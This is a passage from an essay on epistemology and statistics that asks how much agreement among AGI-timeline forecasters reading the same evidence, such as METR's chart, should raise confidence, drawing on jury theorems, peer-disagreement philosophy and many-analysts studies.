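For one forecaster, this is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The table compares the results for larger groups with what the listener would get by multiplying the forecasters' odds as if their forecasts were independent given the truth.

| Forecasters who all say yes | Same evidence | Odds multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
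| 2 | 71% | 73% |
| 3 | 76% | 81% |
| 5 | 79% | 92% |
| 10 | 80% | 99% |

In the table, a listener who hears one forecaster reaches 62% confidence, while the evidence they all share supports 80% when read correctly. Most of her doubt after one report is about whether the forecaster read the evidence correctly. A second reader of the same evidence raises her confidence to 71%, almost as high as the 73% she would reach if the second forecaster had entirely separate evidence. People who would count each reading are therefore right that the listener shouldn't stop at the first, but those who would count the evidence once are right that agreement has a limit. Ten readers of one chart don't justify 99% confidence, and even a thousand wouldn't get her past 80%.

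The likelihood ratio from Goldman's argument also measures each forecaster's contribution. The first forecaster multiplies the listener's odds by 1.63, the second by 1.48, the third by 1.29 and the tenth by about 1.001. By then she is practically certain of the ideal reading, so the next forecaster has about a 70% chance of agreeing whether or not AGI is coming before 2035. That makes him a non-discriminating reflector, even though he copied no one and, unlike the people in Barnett's example who sex chickens by their strut, could easily have disagreed.

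The value of agreement depends on how hard the evidence is to interpret. If each forecaster found the ideal reading 95% of the time, the first would raise the listener's confidence to 77%, and the rest together could add only three points. If each found it 55% of the time, the first would raise her confidence only to 53%, but ten in agreement would raise it to 73%. Counting readings is therefore most useful when the evidence is difficult and individual forecasters are unreliable but still better than chance.

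Disagreement lowers confidence less than one might expect. With these inputs, each forecaster who disagrees cancels one who agrees, so only the margin between the two sides matters. If ten forecasters split seven to three, the listener should be 78% confident, the same as if she had heard from four who all agreed. A margin of four is enough to make the ideal reading fairly clear.

This limit matters to anyone who needs high confidence before acting. The published version of the jury paper, Dietrich and List (2004), proves that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how much doubt counts as reasonable. Similarly, someone whose evidence is known to be right 80% of the time can't become 90% sure of AGI before 2035 by consulting more people who have read it. If she had a second, separate body of evidence of the same quality, and the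 ideal readings of both pointed to AGI before 2035, her odds would be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%.

New evidence can share a hidden source of error with the old, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test on the same patient. Their tests add information, not just interpretations, but something in the patient's physiology could still spoil them all. Similarly, if another organisation measured time horizons with its own tasks and human testers, it would avoid METR's particular errors. But unless it chose a different kind of task, it would still face the problem that easily graded tasks may be unlike ordinary work.

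### What unanimity reveals about the evidence

When ten forecasters all agree, the listener should also question her assumptions. If each had an independent 70% chance of finding the ideal reading of the evidence, all ten would find it only about 3% of the time. A seven to three split would be typical. She should therefore suspect either that the evidence was easier to read than she had assumed or that something besides the evidence led the forecasters to agree.

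The first possibility could raise her confidence above 80%. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of evidence. Strong evidence points the right way 95% of the time, and each forecaster finds its ideal reading 95% of the time. Weak evidence points the right way 65% of the time, and each forecaster finds its ideal reading 55% of the time. On average, the evidence points the right way 80% of the time, and the majority of a large group will be right 80% of the time, as the theorem requires. But a listener who doesn't know which kind of evidence the forecasters have can infer it from their votes. If one forecaster says yes, her confidence should be 71%. If ten all say yes, it should be 95%, because ten people reading weak evidence would hardly ever be unanimous.

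This supports counting readings and doesn't contradict the theorem. The limit has become the 95% that strong evidence supports. But the gain depends on the example's assumption that evidence people find easy to read is also more often right. The hair at the crime scene was very easy to read. A straight line on METR's chart is easy to read as well, and much of the disagreement between Todd and Naam was about whether the easy reading of that line is also the right one.

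### Agreement on a date

Whether AGI will arrive before 2035 is a reasonably balanced question, unlike whether it will arrive in 2031. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that jury theorems have problems with very specific claims. For example, a climate panel may easily recognise that temperatures will rise, but not that they will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks 2031 is the most likely year for AGI might give it only a 15% chance. If asked whether AGI will arrive in 2031, she would say no, and she would be wrong if it did. For dates, it works better to treat each forecast as an estimate with an error.

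Part of the error is shared. If METR's trend is misleading in a way that makes AGI look six years closer than it is, everyone who relies on the trend is six years too early. The rest is individual, and comes from the choices that each forecaster makes separately. When someone averages n forecasts, the individual errors partly cancel out but the shared error stays as it was. If the individual errors are independent of each other and of the shared one, then

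variance of the average's error = σ²(shared) + σ²(individual)/n,

where σ is a standard deviation, the usual measure of the typical size of an error.

In another invented example, the error that forecasters share has a standard deviation of 6 years, and each forecaster's individual error has a standard deviation of 4. One forecaster's total error then has a standard deviation of √(36 + 16), or 7.2 years. Averaging ten forecasters reduces it to √(36 + 1.6), or 6.1 years. Averaging a hundred reduces it to 6.01, and no number of forecasters can bring it below 6. If all 7.2 years had been individual error, averaging ten forecasters would have reduced it to 2.3.

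Statisticians sometimes express this as the number of independent experts that a group is worth. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that m dependent experts are worth k independent ones, where k is at most m. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which deals mainly with normally distributed errors, shows that the upper limits on what such sources provide "tend to be remarkably low". The ten forecasters here are worth 52/37.6, or about 1.4, independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 52/36, or about 1.44.

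A listener can't detect the shared error by comparing the forecasts, because it moves every date in the same direction. The dates differ only because of the individual errors. If ten dates have a standard deviation of 4 years, the textbook formula for the precision of an average gives 4/√10, or 1.3 years, but the real figure is 6.1. If all ten forecasters name the same year, she learns that their individual errors are small, but she should still expect to be off by about 6 years.

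Even so, the average is better than a forecaster picked at random. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) defines a crowd as wise if its combined estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the estimate of a randomly chosen member. The ten forecasters meet this definition, with an expected squared error of 37.6 for their average and 52 for a random member, but their average is still six years off.

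Averaging has a different weakness when forecasters know different things. According to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), a weighted average gives shared information the right weight but private information too little. If ten people all learn something that should bring their forecasts forward by five years, and each updates accordingly, the average also moves by five years, but if only one of them learns it, the average moves by just six months. The average also moves too little when one reader of a chart notices a flaw that the other nine missed. Averaging therefore suits a group whose members have read the same material in much the same way, and it loses the most information when one member knows or notices something the others don't.

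### When the readers share a mistake

In Dietrich and List's model, a large enough group always finds the ideal reading of the evidence because the model assumes that members' readings are independent given that evidence. AGI forecasters are less likely to satisfy this assumption than any other in the model.

Dietrich and Spiekermann explain why with the idea of a common cause, which is anything that influences two or more opinions. Shared evidence is one kind. Another kind is unrelated to the question, such as sunny weather that puts every juror in a forgiving mood. Someone who knows the defendant is innocent and has seen all the evidence can still take one juror's vote to acquit as a sign of good weather, and so as a reason to expect the next juror to acquit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds common causes that affect how people think, such as shared concepts, methods and hypotheses.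 Todd's rule about not betting against straight lines would be an example if many forecasters have learned it.

The obvious way to make opinions independent is to hold every common cause fixed, along with the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this combination the "decision problem". Once it is fixed, opinions are independent as long as people don't influence one another and, roughly, the truth doesn't itself depend on things that affected their opinions separately. But fixing it makes the theorem's other assumption, that jurors are more often right than wrong, less plausible. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann's survey chapter *Jury Theorems*, a juror may be right in most trials, but not in most trials where an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. The chapter describes a "fundamental tension" between the two assumptions, because holding more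 circumstances fixed makes independence more plausible and competence less so.

Their simplest solution is to allow for hard problems. Each person is right with probability p on an easy problem and 1 − p on a hard one. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of problems that are easy. Larger groups therefore do better if most problems are easy and worse if most are hard.

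In the AGI example, agreement raises confidence less when forecasters can share a mistaken assumption. Suppose they all rely on one assumption to interpret the evidence, and it has a 75% chance of being sound, whether or not the evidence is misleading. If it is sound, each forecaster finds the ideal reading 90% of the time. If it isn't, each finds it only 10% of the time. A single forecaster still finds the ideal reading 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, so the first yes raises the listener's confidence to 62%, as before. But three forecasters who agree now raise it only to 65%, and ten who agree also raise it to 65%.

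The majority in this version reaches the ideal reading only when the shared assumption is sound. The limit is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%, where the second term covers cases in which a bad assumption and misleading evidence cancel out. Each forecaster is as accurate as before, and the evidence is as good, but the gain from hearing more of them has fallen from 18 points to 3. To know which figure applies, the listener needs to know why forecasters misread the evidence when they do. She can't learn this from their individual track records or their agreement.

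Some results suggest that groups usually judge better than individuals. In *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) proved that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups, under premises they consider defensible. The main premise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that competence is at least as likely to be above one half by any given amount as to be below it by the same amount. For example, problems that people get right 70% of the time are at least as common as problems they get right 30% of the time. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022), which applies jury theorems to disputes in philosophy, similarly concludes that as long as dependence is moderate, a group's lowest possible competence is higher than the average competence of its members.

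But this conclusion depends on the premise about competence, and it isn't enough for most problems to be easy. Suppose that forecasters are right 95% of the time on easy problems and 45% of the time on hard ones, and that 60% of problems are easy. One forecaster is right 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 75% of the time. A majority of three does slightly better, at 77%, but a majority of eleven or more does worse than a single forecaster, and its accuracy falls towards 60% as the group grows. On a hard problem, each forecaster is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so a single one is often right by luck, but the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. If AGI forecasters share a bias too weak to notice in any one of them, a survey of several hundred could be a worse guide than one of them chosen at random.

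Dietrich and Spiekermann offer some reassurance about the extreme case, in which people are wrong more often than right. Anyone who noticed her repeated failures could reverse her opinions and become right more often than wrong. Forecasters can do something like this for recurring questions, such as how well the next AI model will score on a test. But AGI will arrive at most once, so they can't count their failures and correct for them beforehand.

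## Does agreement tell anything to someone who has read the evidence?

The listener in the jury example knows only what the forecasters say. But many people who follow AGI forecasts have studied METR's chart themselves, formed a view about it, and then found that someone they respect has come to the same view. Here, a "reader" is someone in that position, and an "outsider" is someone who has only the forecasts.

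An outsider depends on forecasters to learn what the charts support, and one forecast of AGI before 2035 raised her probability of it from 50% to 62%. A reader who has studied the charts herself can't learn anything new about AI progress from a colleague who has studied the same ones. The colleague's agreement is evidence only about whether she read the charts well, and philosophers disagree about how much that evidence should change her forecast.

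Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, suggests that people who have forgotten their evidence but remember their conclusions might be unable to do better than average those conclusions, as someone who never saw the evidence would. He finds it odd to treat people who still have the evidence the same way. His opponents think that having the evidence helps less than it seems to.

### Averaging two readings

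On a conciliatory view, someone who learns that an equally good judge of the same evidence disagrees with her should move towards that judge's opinion. Adam Elga's version, the Equal Weight View, gives both opinions the same weight. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (Jehle and Fitelson 2009) quotes the standard example, which comes from David Christensen. Five friends split a restaurant bill evenly with a 20% tip. One works out in his head that each share is $43, and another gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Both friends feel sure of their answers, and his only reason to think she made the mistake is that her answer differs from his.

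If we turn this into a rule in the obvious way, by averaging the two probabilities, the result depends on the order in which people meet. Suppose a forecaster at 30% meets a colleague at 50% and then one at 80%. She moves to 40% and then to 60%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends up at 52.5%. Jehle and Fitelson found that order also matters when people learn new facts. In one of their examples, two people who learn a fact and then average their opinions arrive at 51%, but they arrive at 59% if they average first.

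Averaging also gives agreement no weight as evidence. Two readers who are each at 62% stay at 62%, even if they are surprised to agree. Christensen himself gives a counterexample. A doctor calculates a dosage and is 97% confident in it, after allowing for the chance of a mistake. An equally qualified colleague separately calculates the same dosage and is 96% confident in it. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though the colleague has just confirmed the answer.

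### Multiplying the odds

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a rule that can push confidence beyond what either person started with. If one person gives a claim probability p and the other gives it q, both should move to

pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

This is the same as multiplying their odds. The doctor's confidence would rise to 99.9%. If two spectators at a close horse race are each 80% confident that Horse A won, they should both become 94% confident. The paper calls this effect synergy.

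Multiplying the odds is justified because a colleague's number is itself evidence. Suppose a colleague always rounds to the nearest tenth. If a claim is true, the chance that he reports 10% is 1/55, the chance that he reports 20% is 2/55, and so on up to 10/55 for 100%. If the claim is false, the chances run the other way, from 10/55 for 0% down to 1/55 for 90%. A report of 80% then has a chance of 8/55 if the claim is true and 2/55 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 4, which is also the odds that the colleague himself gives. Anyone who expects reports like these and applies Bayes' rule will therefore multiply their own odds by the colleague's. Easwaran and his coauthors offer this as a shortcut for people who can't work out in advance how likely a colleague was to report each number.

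The shortcut counts shared evidence more than once. Suppose a chart by itself should move anyone's odds on AGI before 2035 from 1:1 to 4:1. If two people have seen it and each reports 4:1, the shortcut moves them both to 16:1. With five people, it would move them to 1,024:1, although there is still only one chart. Easwaran and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest several repairs, each for a different situation.

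One fix is to divide out whatever people already agreed on. Suppose some friends are planning a beach day in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. If one of them puts the chance of sun at 80%, the others learn nothing, because they all started at 80%. If she puts it at 90%, she has probably seen a forecast, and a friend who has seen nothing should move to 90% too. This method would suit AGI forecasters who had agreed on what METR's chart supports and then studied other evidence.

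Another fix is to give less weight to people who have already conferred. If two people who each start at 60% confer and multiply their odds, both end at 69%. If a third person at 80% then treats their reports as separate, she reaches 95%, but she has counted each original estimate twice. She should count the pair as one person at 69%, which takes her to 90%.

Neither repair helps when people agree on what the shared evidence supports. In that case, Easwaran and colleagues multiply the odds on what the evidence supports, not the odds on the event itself. They imagine two meteorologists with the same data, each certain that the data make rain either 60% or 40% likely. Each leans towards 60%, with a 75% chance of being right, and so puts the chance of rain at 55%. When they find that they agree, they multiply their odds of 3:1 by 3:1 and become 90% confident that the figure is 60%. Their forecast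 of rain rises only to 58%. Multiplying their odds on rain would have raised it to 59.9%.

The AGI example from the jury model works in the same way. A reader who takes the charts to make AGI before 2035 80% likely rather than 20%, and who thinks her readings are right 70% of the time, starts at 62%. A colleague who is equally reliable then reads the charts in the same way. Her odds on having read them correctly go from 7:3 to 49:9, which is 84.5%, and her forecast becomes

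0.845 × 0.8 + 0.155 × 0.2 ≈ 71%.

Multiplying the odds from the two 62% forecasts would have given a probability of 73%. That is too high because it treats her colleague's forecast as new evidence about AI progress, when it is only a second opinion on the same evidence. She also ends up with the same probability as an outsider who has heard both forecasts. If she trusts her own reading of the evidence only as far as its track record warrants, she is in effect an outsider who heard her own forecast first.

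The restaurant bill is an exception, as Easwaran and colleagues point out. The friends share all the relevant evidence, but the total on the bill settles what each of them owes, so the answer the evidence supports is also the true one. Someone who is 70% sure of her sum can multiply odds directly when a friend gets the same answer, and become 84.5% sure of it. The same applies when two forecasters separately calculate when METR's trend would reach a month of work, but not when they judge whether the trend will last, because their shared evidence doesn't settle that.

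### Does it matter who read the evidence correctly?

All of this assumes that the reader should treat her own reading as a report from a somewhat reliable source. Defenders of steadfast views think she may be entitled to give it more weight than that. On their view, if the charts support 80% and she saw that they do, she already has good grounds for 80%, and the colleague's agreement adds nothing. Kelly once held a view of this kind. In *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, he maintained that knowing about disagreement is not a good reason for skepticism. He also doubted that another person's belief could matter to someone who already has all the evidence behind it, mainly because she would be counting that evidence twice.

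He still thinks that conciliatory views make it too easy for a belief to count as reasonable. Suppose two people have evidence that supports only 30% confidence in a claim, and both misjudge it badly, one putting the claim at 70% and the other at 90%. They then average their opinions. On the Equal Weight View, 80% is now the reasonable conclusion for both of them, although each can offer the other only the same weak evidence. Two AGI readers who both misread the charts would likewise reach 71% when the charts supported 20%.

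But Kelly no longer thinks that a reader who is right can ignore her colleagues. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture alone in her study and becomes practically certain of it. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, and each examines it separately and wrongly calls it unsound. Kelly thinks she should still become less confident, because she can't be sure that she is the one who judged the proof correctly. By the same reasoning, she should have become more confident if her colleagues had accepted the proof, at least if she had allowed for the possibility of a mistake.

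Kelly instead proposes the Total Evidence View, under which a reader should consider both the charts and the opinions about them. The opinions are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about what other evidence supports. Feldman (2009) similarly argued that the only true general principle here is to follow the evidence, but that higher-order evidence can greatly affect what someone is justified in believing. Kelly gives no formula for combining the two kinds of evidence, so his view yields only a range in the AGI example.

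| View | Charts support 80%, reader alone | Same, one colleague agrees | Charts support 20% but reader misread them | Same, colleague misread them too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciliatory | 62% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| Steadfast | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Total evidence | 62–80% | 71–80% | 20–62% | 20–71% |

The steadfast row is accurate about what the charts support, but it is hard to use as advice because a reader who misread the charts thinks she belongs in the first two columns. The conciliatory row is easy to follow because she doesn't need to know which column she is in, but Kelly dislikes it for the same reason.

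The disagreement is about whether a judgment screens off the evidence behind it. One fact screens off another if, once we know the first, the second no longer affects how likely something is. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, argues that many popular theories in epistemology depend on the principle that judgments screen evidence, which he thinks is false. On that principle, once a reader knows that she has judged the charts to favour AGI before 2035, the charts should no longer affect how likely she thinks it is. Dietrich and List's jury model assumes the reverse, that evidence screens off judgments. Once the evidence is fixed, votes provide no further information about the truth. On this model, someone who could see perfectly what the charts support would learn nothing more about when AGI will arrive from anyone's opinion, including her own.

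Kelly argues against letting judgments screen evidence completely. If opinions are all that matter once people have formed them, this should be as true of one person as of two. Someone who reads a chart alone and settles on 70% would then be reasonable, and would have been just as reasonable at 60% or 80%. Believing something would be no different from believing it for good reason. A conciliatory reader can reply that she discounts her opinion for her record, which is how a reading that the charts support 80% became a forecast of 62%. On this view, holding a belief isn't enough to make it reasonable, but careful and careless readers with the same record would still end up with the same forecast.

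Conciliatory views also face a problem when applied to themselves. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes the Equal Weight View, so anyone who does has to become less confident of it when able philosophers reject it. Kelly, when he held a steadfast view, admitted that he found it somewhat unsettling to have so many people disagree with him, but thought he would lose the feeling if he were more rational.

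For AGI forecasts, the conciliatory numbers are probably the safer guide. A proof can be very strong evidence for someone who understands it, and Kelly is right that one colleague's mistake shouldn't outweigh it. But very little in a reading of METR's chart can be checked the way a proof can. A reader can check each step when she calculates a date from a doubling time, but not when she decides that the trend will continue. She also has an advantage over the outsider where she can check, because she can ask her colleague for his reasons. If he trusts a measurement above 16 hours because he missed METR's warning about it, she can discount his agreement.

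Kelly accepts that as more people weigh in, their opinions eventually outweigh the evidence itself. If a great many generally reliable people separately commit the same fallacy, he thinks it will usually be reasonable for them to believe the result. He considers this unlikely, and he is right if the readers are independent. Ten independent people who are each right 70% of the time would all misread the same charts about six times in a million. But if they all relied on the shared assumption from the jury example, which has a 25% chance of being unsound, all ten would misread the charts about 9% of the time. A reader who becomes more confident because ten colleagues agree is therefore relying heavily on their not having learned the same bad rule.

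### When the charts permit more than one forecast

The discussion so far has assumed that the charts have one ideal reading. Many philosophers doubt that evidence works like that. Richard Feldman named and endorses the *uniqueness thesis*, the claim that for any body of evidence and any proposition, exactly one level of confidence is rational. Roger White argued for it at length in 2005 but did not endorse it. Permissivists, including Kelly and Miriam Schoenfield, think that the same evidence can make several levels of confidence reasonable.

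Uniqueness is very demanding. If 70% is the right confidence in AGI before 2035, Uniqueness implies that a forecaster at 69% has made a mistake. In Bayesian terms, it requires a single correct set of starting probabilities, and Kelly notes that even Bayesians who want strict limits on starting probabilities rarely go that far. Permissivism seems more natural for METR's confidential evidence about Anthropic, which METR thought had several plausible interpretations.

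However, permissivism makes agreement harder to explain. Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one at 70% and the other slightly lower, who each recognise that both opinions are reasonable. He thinks neither has to change their opinion when they meet. But if a difference within the reasonable range gives them no reason to change their opinions, it is hard to see why agreement within that range should make them more confident. Suppose any median from 2028 to 2034 is reasonable given the charts, and two readers both choose 2029. Their agreement can't be explained by their having found the one correct reading, because the charts support more than one.

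Someone who believes in uniqueness can answer yes, because on their view the charts support only one forecast. Competent people tend to find it, and there are many more ways to miss it than to find it, so when two people who worked separately both say 2029, the most likely explanation is that the charts support 2029. Some philosophers argue for uniqueness on the ground that it explains why we can rely on one another's opinions. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) criticises this argument using the rule of multiplying odds. It builds on Franz Dietrich's proof that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

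Permissivists can give a less flattering explanation of agreement. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Both groups knew the arguments on each side, and Cohen couldn't believe the split was an accident. The Oxford philosophers' agreement reflected where they had been taught. If two readers of METR's chart both settle on 2029, their agreement may likewise show only that they started from similar assumptions.

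Forecasters may also share less evidence than they think. Easwaran and colleagues doubt that philosophers can say clearly what it means for two people to have the same evidence. Two experts at sexing chicks might look at the same bird and be 70% and 90% confident that it is male, without either knowing which features she is responding to. An engineer and an economist who look at METR's chart bring years of experience that neither could write down. If that experience is a good guide to whether trends last, their agreement reflects some of it, and a reader who has only the chart should take that agreement into account. Kelly's own test for using other people's opinions allows this, because it counts a belief as evidence if, like litmus paper, it reliably indicates how things are. A belief can do that even if the evidence would also have permitted a different one.

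The best permissivist answer, though, concerns forecasters known to start from different probabilities. Suppose that before seeing any charts, one gave AGI before 2035 a 20% chance and another gave it 50%. If the charts only double the odds, the two end up at 33% and 67%. If the charts multiply the odds by 50, they end up at 93% and 98%. Both pairs of conclusions may be reasonable, but only strong evidence brings the two forecasters close together. From their agreement, a reader can therefore infer that her own forecast probably doesn't depend much on where she started, which she can't easily find out by looking at the charts again. If both forecasters had started at 50%, they would have agreed however weak the charts were.

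## What happens when separate people judge identical evidence?

The argument for counting each forecaster's reading assumes that competent people can study the same evidence and reach different conclusions. If they nearly always agreed, a second reading would only check the first for careless errors. Since 2018, researchers in several fields have tested this assumption on their colleagues by giving dozens of teams the same data and question, then comparing the answers.

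### One data set, many answers

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Every team had the same records of about 2,000 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine didn't. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means skin tone made no difference and 2 means dark skin doubled the odds of a red card. The estimates still varied this much after the teams had commented on one another's methods.

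A brain imaging study had similar results. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. The teams tested nine claims about which brain regions would respond to gains and losses, and no two teams processed the scans the same way. They largely agreed about four of the claims, with 84% confirming one and about 6% confirming each of the other three. They were more divided on the remaining five, with between 21% and 37% confirming each.

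Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies (*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, 2022). The teams all used the same international survey data and together ran more than 1,200 statistical models. About a quarter of the models showed a significant negative effect, about a sixth a significant positive one, and the rest no clear effect. Most teams rejected the hypothesis, but about a quarter accepted it.

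An even larger project in ecology, *Same data, different analysts* (Gould, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), recruited 174 teams and offered them two data sets, one on blue tits and the other on grass cover and eucalyptus seedlings. Nearly all the teams that studied blue tits found that chicks with more siblings grow less, but their estimates ranged from a large effect to almost none, and a few pointed the other way. In the eucalyptus data, the average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the results were statistically significant in one direction or the other.

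### Why the teams disagreed

There is little evidence that results differed because some analysts were better than others. Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences, and the analysts' ratings of one another's work didn't explain them either. In the ecology project, results far from the average got no worse reviews than results close to it. Breznau and colleagues catalogued more than a hundred decisions that teams had made, but over 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained. The brain-imaging project had more success explaining the differences. Its teams' answers depended partly on how much their methods smoothed the images, which software they used, and how they corrected for testing thousands of points at once.

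Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the football data and concluded that some of the disagreement arose because the teams had understood their task in different ways. For example, a team could measure the overall gap in red cards between light-skinned and dark-skinned players, or try to isolate discrimination by referees. When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed a precise question, the results varied only within a narrow range. The same problem could also affect comparisons of AGI forecasts, because "AGI" is a much vaguer term than "red card".

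The immigration results also look less chaotic when the size of the effects is considered. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) replied that the estimates were consistently small, so the teams were mostly disagreeing about whether a tiny effect differed from zero. George Borjas and Nate Breznau later found in the same data that teams whose members favoured immigration tended to estimate a more positive effect on support for social programmes, while teams opposed to it tended to estimate a more negative one. The original paper had largely missed this pattern. Peers gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views on either side. Two teams could therefore work separately, make no arithmetical mistakes, and still agree because they had the same politics.

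### What the teams' agreement was worth

These studies support one step in the argument for counting readings. Even specialists don't automatically agree about shared data, so a listener can learn something from their agreement. But a handful of people who agree may come from a deeply divided group. Someone who picked five of the 29 football teams at random would have had about a 13% chance of getting five that all reported a significant bias. They would then have seen no sign that nearly a third of the teams had found no significant bias.

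The teams' disagreement doesn't show that their judgments were good. When Chad rolled a die to decide whether to copy Beth's exam answer, nobody could predict what he would write, but his answer still added nothing. Analysts who disagree because of arbitrary choices may be a bit like Chad. Their disagreement shows only that agreement wasn't guaranteed, and a listener also needs to know whether they agree more often when the data support the conclusion.

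The brain-imaging project is the most reassuring on this point. Before answering yes or no to each claim, every team mapped activity across the whole brain, and these maps were often very similar even when the final answers differed. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps, they found a significant consensus about which regions were active. The teams were detecting the same activity, and much of their disagreement came from using different thresholds for what counted as an effect. Two AGI forecasters might likewise give almost the same probabilities for every year and still disagree about whether AGI is "likely" by 2035.

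In the same project, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran prediction markets in which researchers in the field bet on how many teams would confirm each claim. Traders who had analysed the data themselves overestimated the number, as did the other traders.

The football data could also have caused a shared error, because the records don't include how many serious fouls each player committed. If one group of players committed more of them, every research team's result would be off in the same direction.

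A study in finance makes it possible to compare the two kinds of error. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, had 164 teams test the same six hypotheses on the same trading data. The spread between teams was about as large as the standard error, the usual measure of how far a result could be off because the sample is limited. All the teams had the same sample, so they also shared the error that came from it. We can put this into the earlier formula for averaging forecasts. If the shared and individual errors have the same variance, σ², then one team's error has a variance of 2σ², while the average of a great many teams still has a variance of σ². The whole crowd is therefore worth only two independent teams:

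(σ² + σ²) / σ² = 2.

Even this is probably too generous, because the standard error doesn't account for flaws such as the missing fouls. Still, using many teams instead of one would halve the expected squared error, which is a good reason to ask for a second reading.

Menkveld and colleagues also found that the teams' answers moved closer together after peer feedback. Some teams may have been correcting mistakes, and some may have been conforming. The teams also underestimated how much their answers would differ. Someone who underestimates how much AGI forecasters will differ will give their agreement too little weight, because she didn't expect them to disagree.

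### Do listeners notice a shared source?

A listener also has to recognise when several opinions contain the same information. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this with 234 people, mostly students at the University of Bonn. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for closer estimates. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced a separate estimate.

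One group saw the numbers produced by all four computers, A, B, C and D. The other group saw A's number and the averages of A with B, A with C, and A with D. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could work out each of the other numbers by doubling an average and subtracting A's number. In one task, the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their mean, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging these gives 9.88, which is too high because all four include A's high number. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

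The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. With the basic payments, people who saw the averages earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. Misunderstanding the set-up didn't cause this, because everyone first had to pass a test that included using the computers' numbers to calculate what participants would see.

The bias can be expressed as a number χ, which is 0 for someone who fully untangles the averages and 1 for someone who takes them at face value. The participant's estimate is then

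mean of all four numbers + (3/8) × χ × (A's number − mean of the other three).

In the basic version of the experiment, Enke and Zimmermann measured a median χ of 0.68 among people who saw the averages and 0.05 among those who didn't. With a χ of 0.68, computer A gets about half the weight in the final estimate, although it should get a quarter. But most people either solved the problem almost perfectly or showed almost the full bias, with few in between. People with better school grades and reasoning scores tended to do better. Tripling the payments made participants spend longer on the tasks but barely changed the bias.

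Most of the participants who answered incorrectly could probably have done the arithmetic. In a version with only two computers and one average, the median bias was zero. Some of the bias returned when people saw more messages based on the same two computers, even though the calculation was no harder. When Enke and Zimmermann had the same people switch between the two formats, the vast majority answered correctly. The contrast apparently made them notice that A's number was being repeated.

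A reader of AGI forecasts has a harder version of this problem. METR's chart is like computer A, and each forecaster relies partly on the chart and partly on other things. The reader doesn't know how much each forecast depends on the chart, so she can't subtract its influence even if she remembers to try. Forecasters can help by saying where their information came from. Pilditch and colleagues give the example of a neighbour who reports that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10pm. If three more neighbours report the same details, the listener knows that there was one sighting. She couldn't know that if all four had told her only that "someone saw a bear".

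### Two readings of the same sample

The averages in Bonn were exact, so nobody had to interpret them. *Shared Evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2019) reports an experiment that is closer to several people reading one chart. Its 196 online participants judged whether a patient had a disease, starting from a 50% chance. They couldn't examine the patient's cell samples, so they relied on reports from lab technicians. A sample contained a certain marker 90% of the time if the patient was ill and 10% if not. A technician reported the marker 80% of the time when it was there and 20% when it wasn't.

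One positive report should raise the chance of disease from 50% to 74%. For some participants, the second technician then examined the same sample as the first, while for others he examined a new one. The sample is the shared evidence here, and each technician's report is a reading of it. If both technicians report the marker, Bayes' rule gives

- 0.74² / (0.74² + 0.26²) ≈ 89% for two different samples, and
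- (0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.2²) / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 85% for the same sample.

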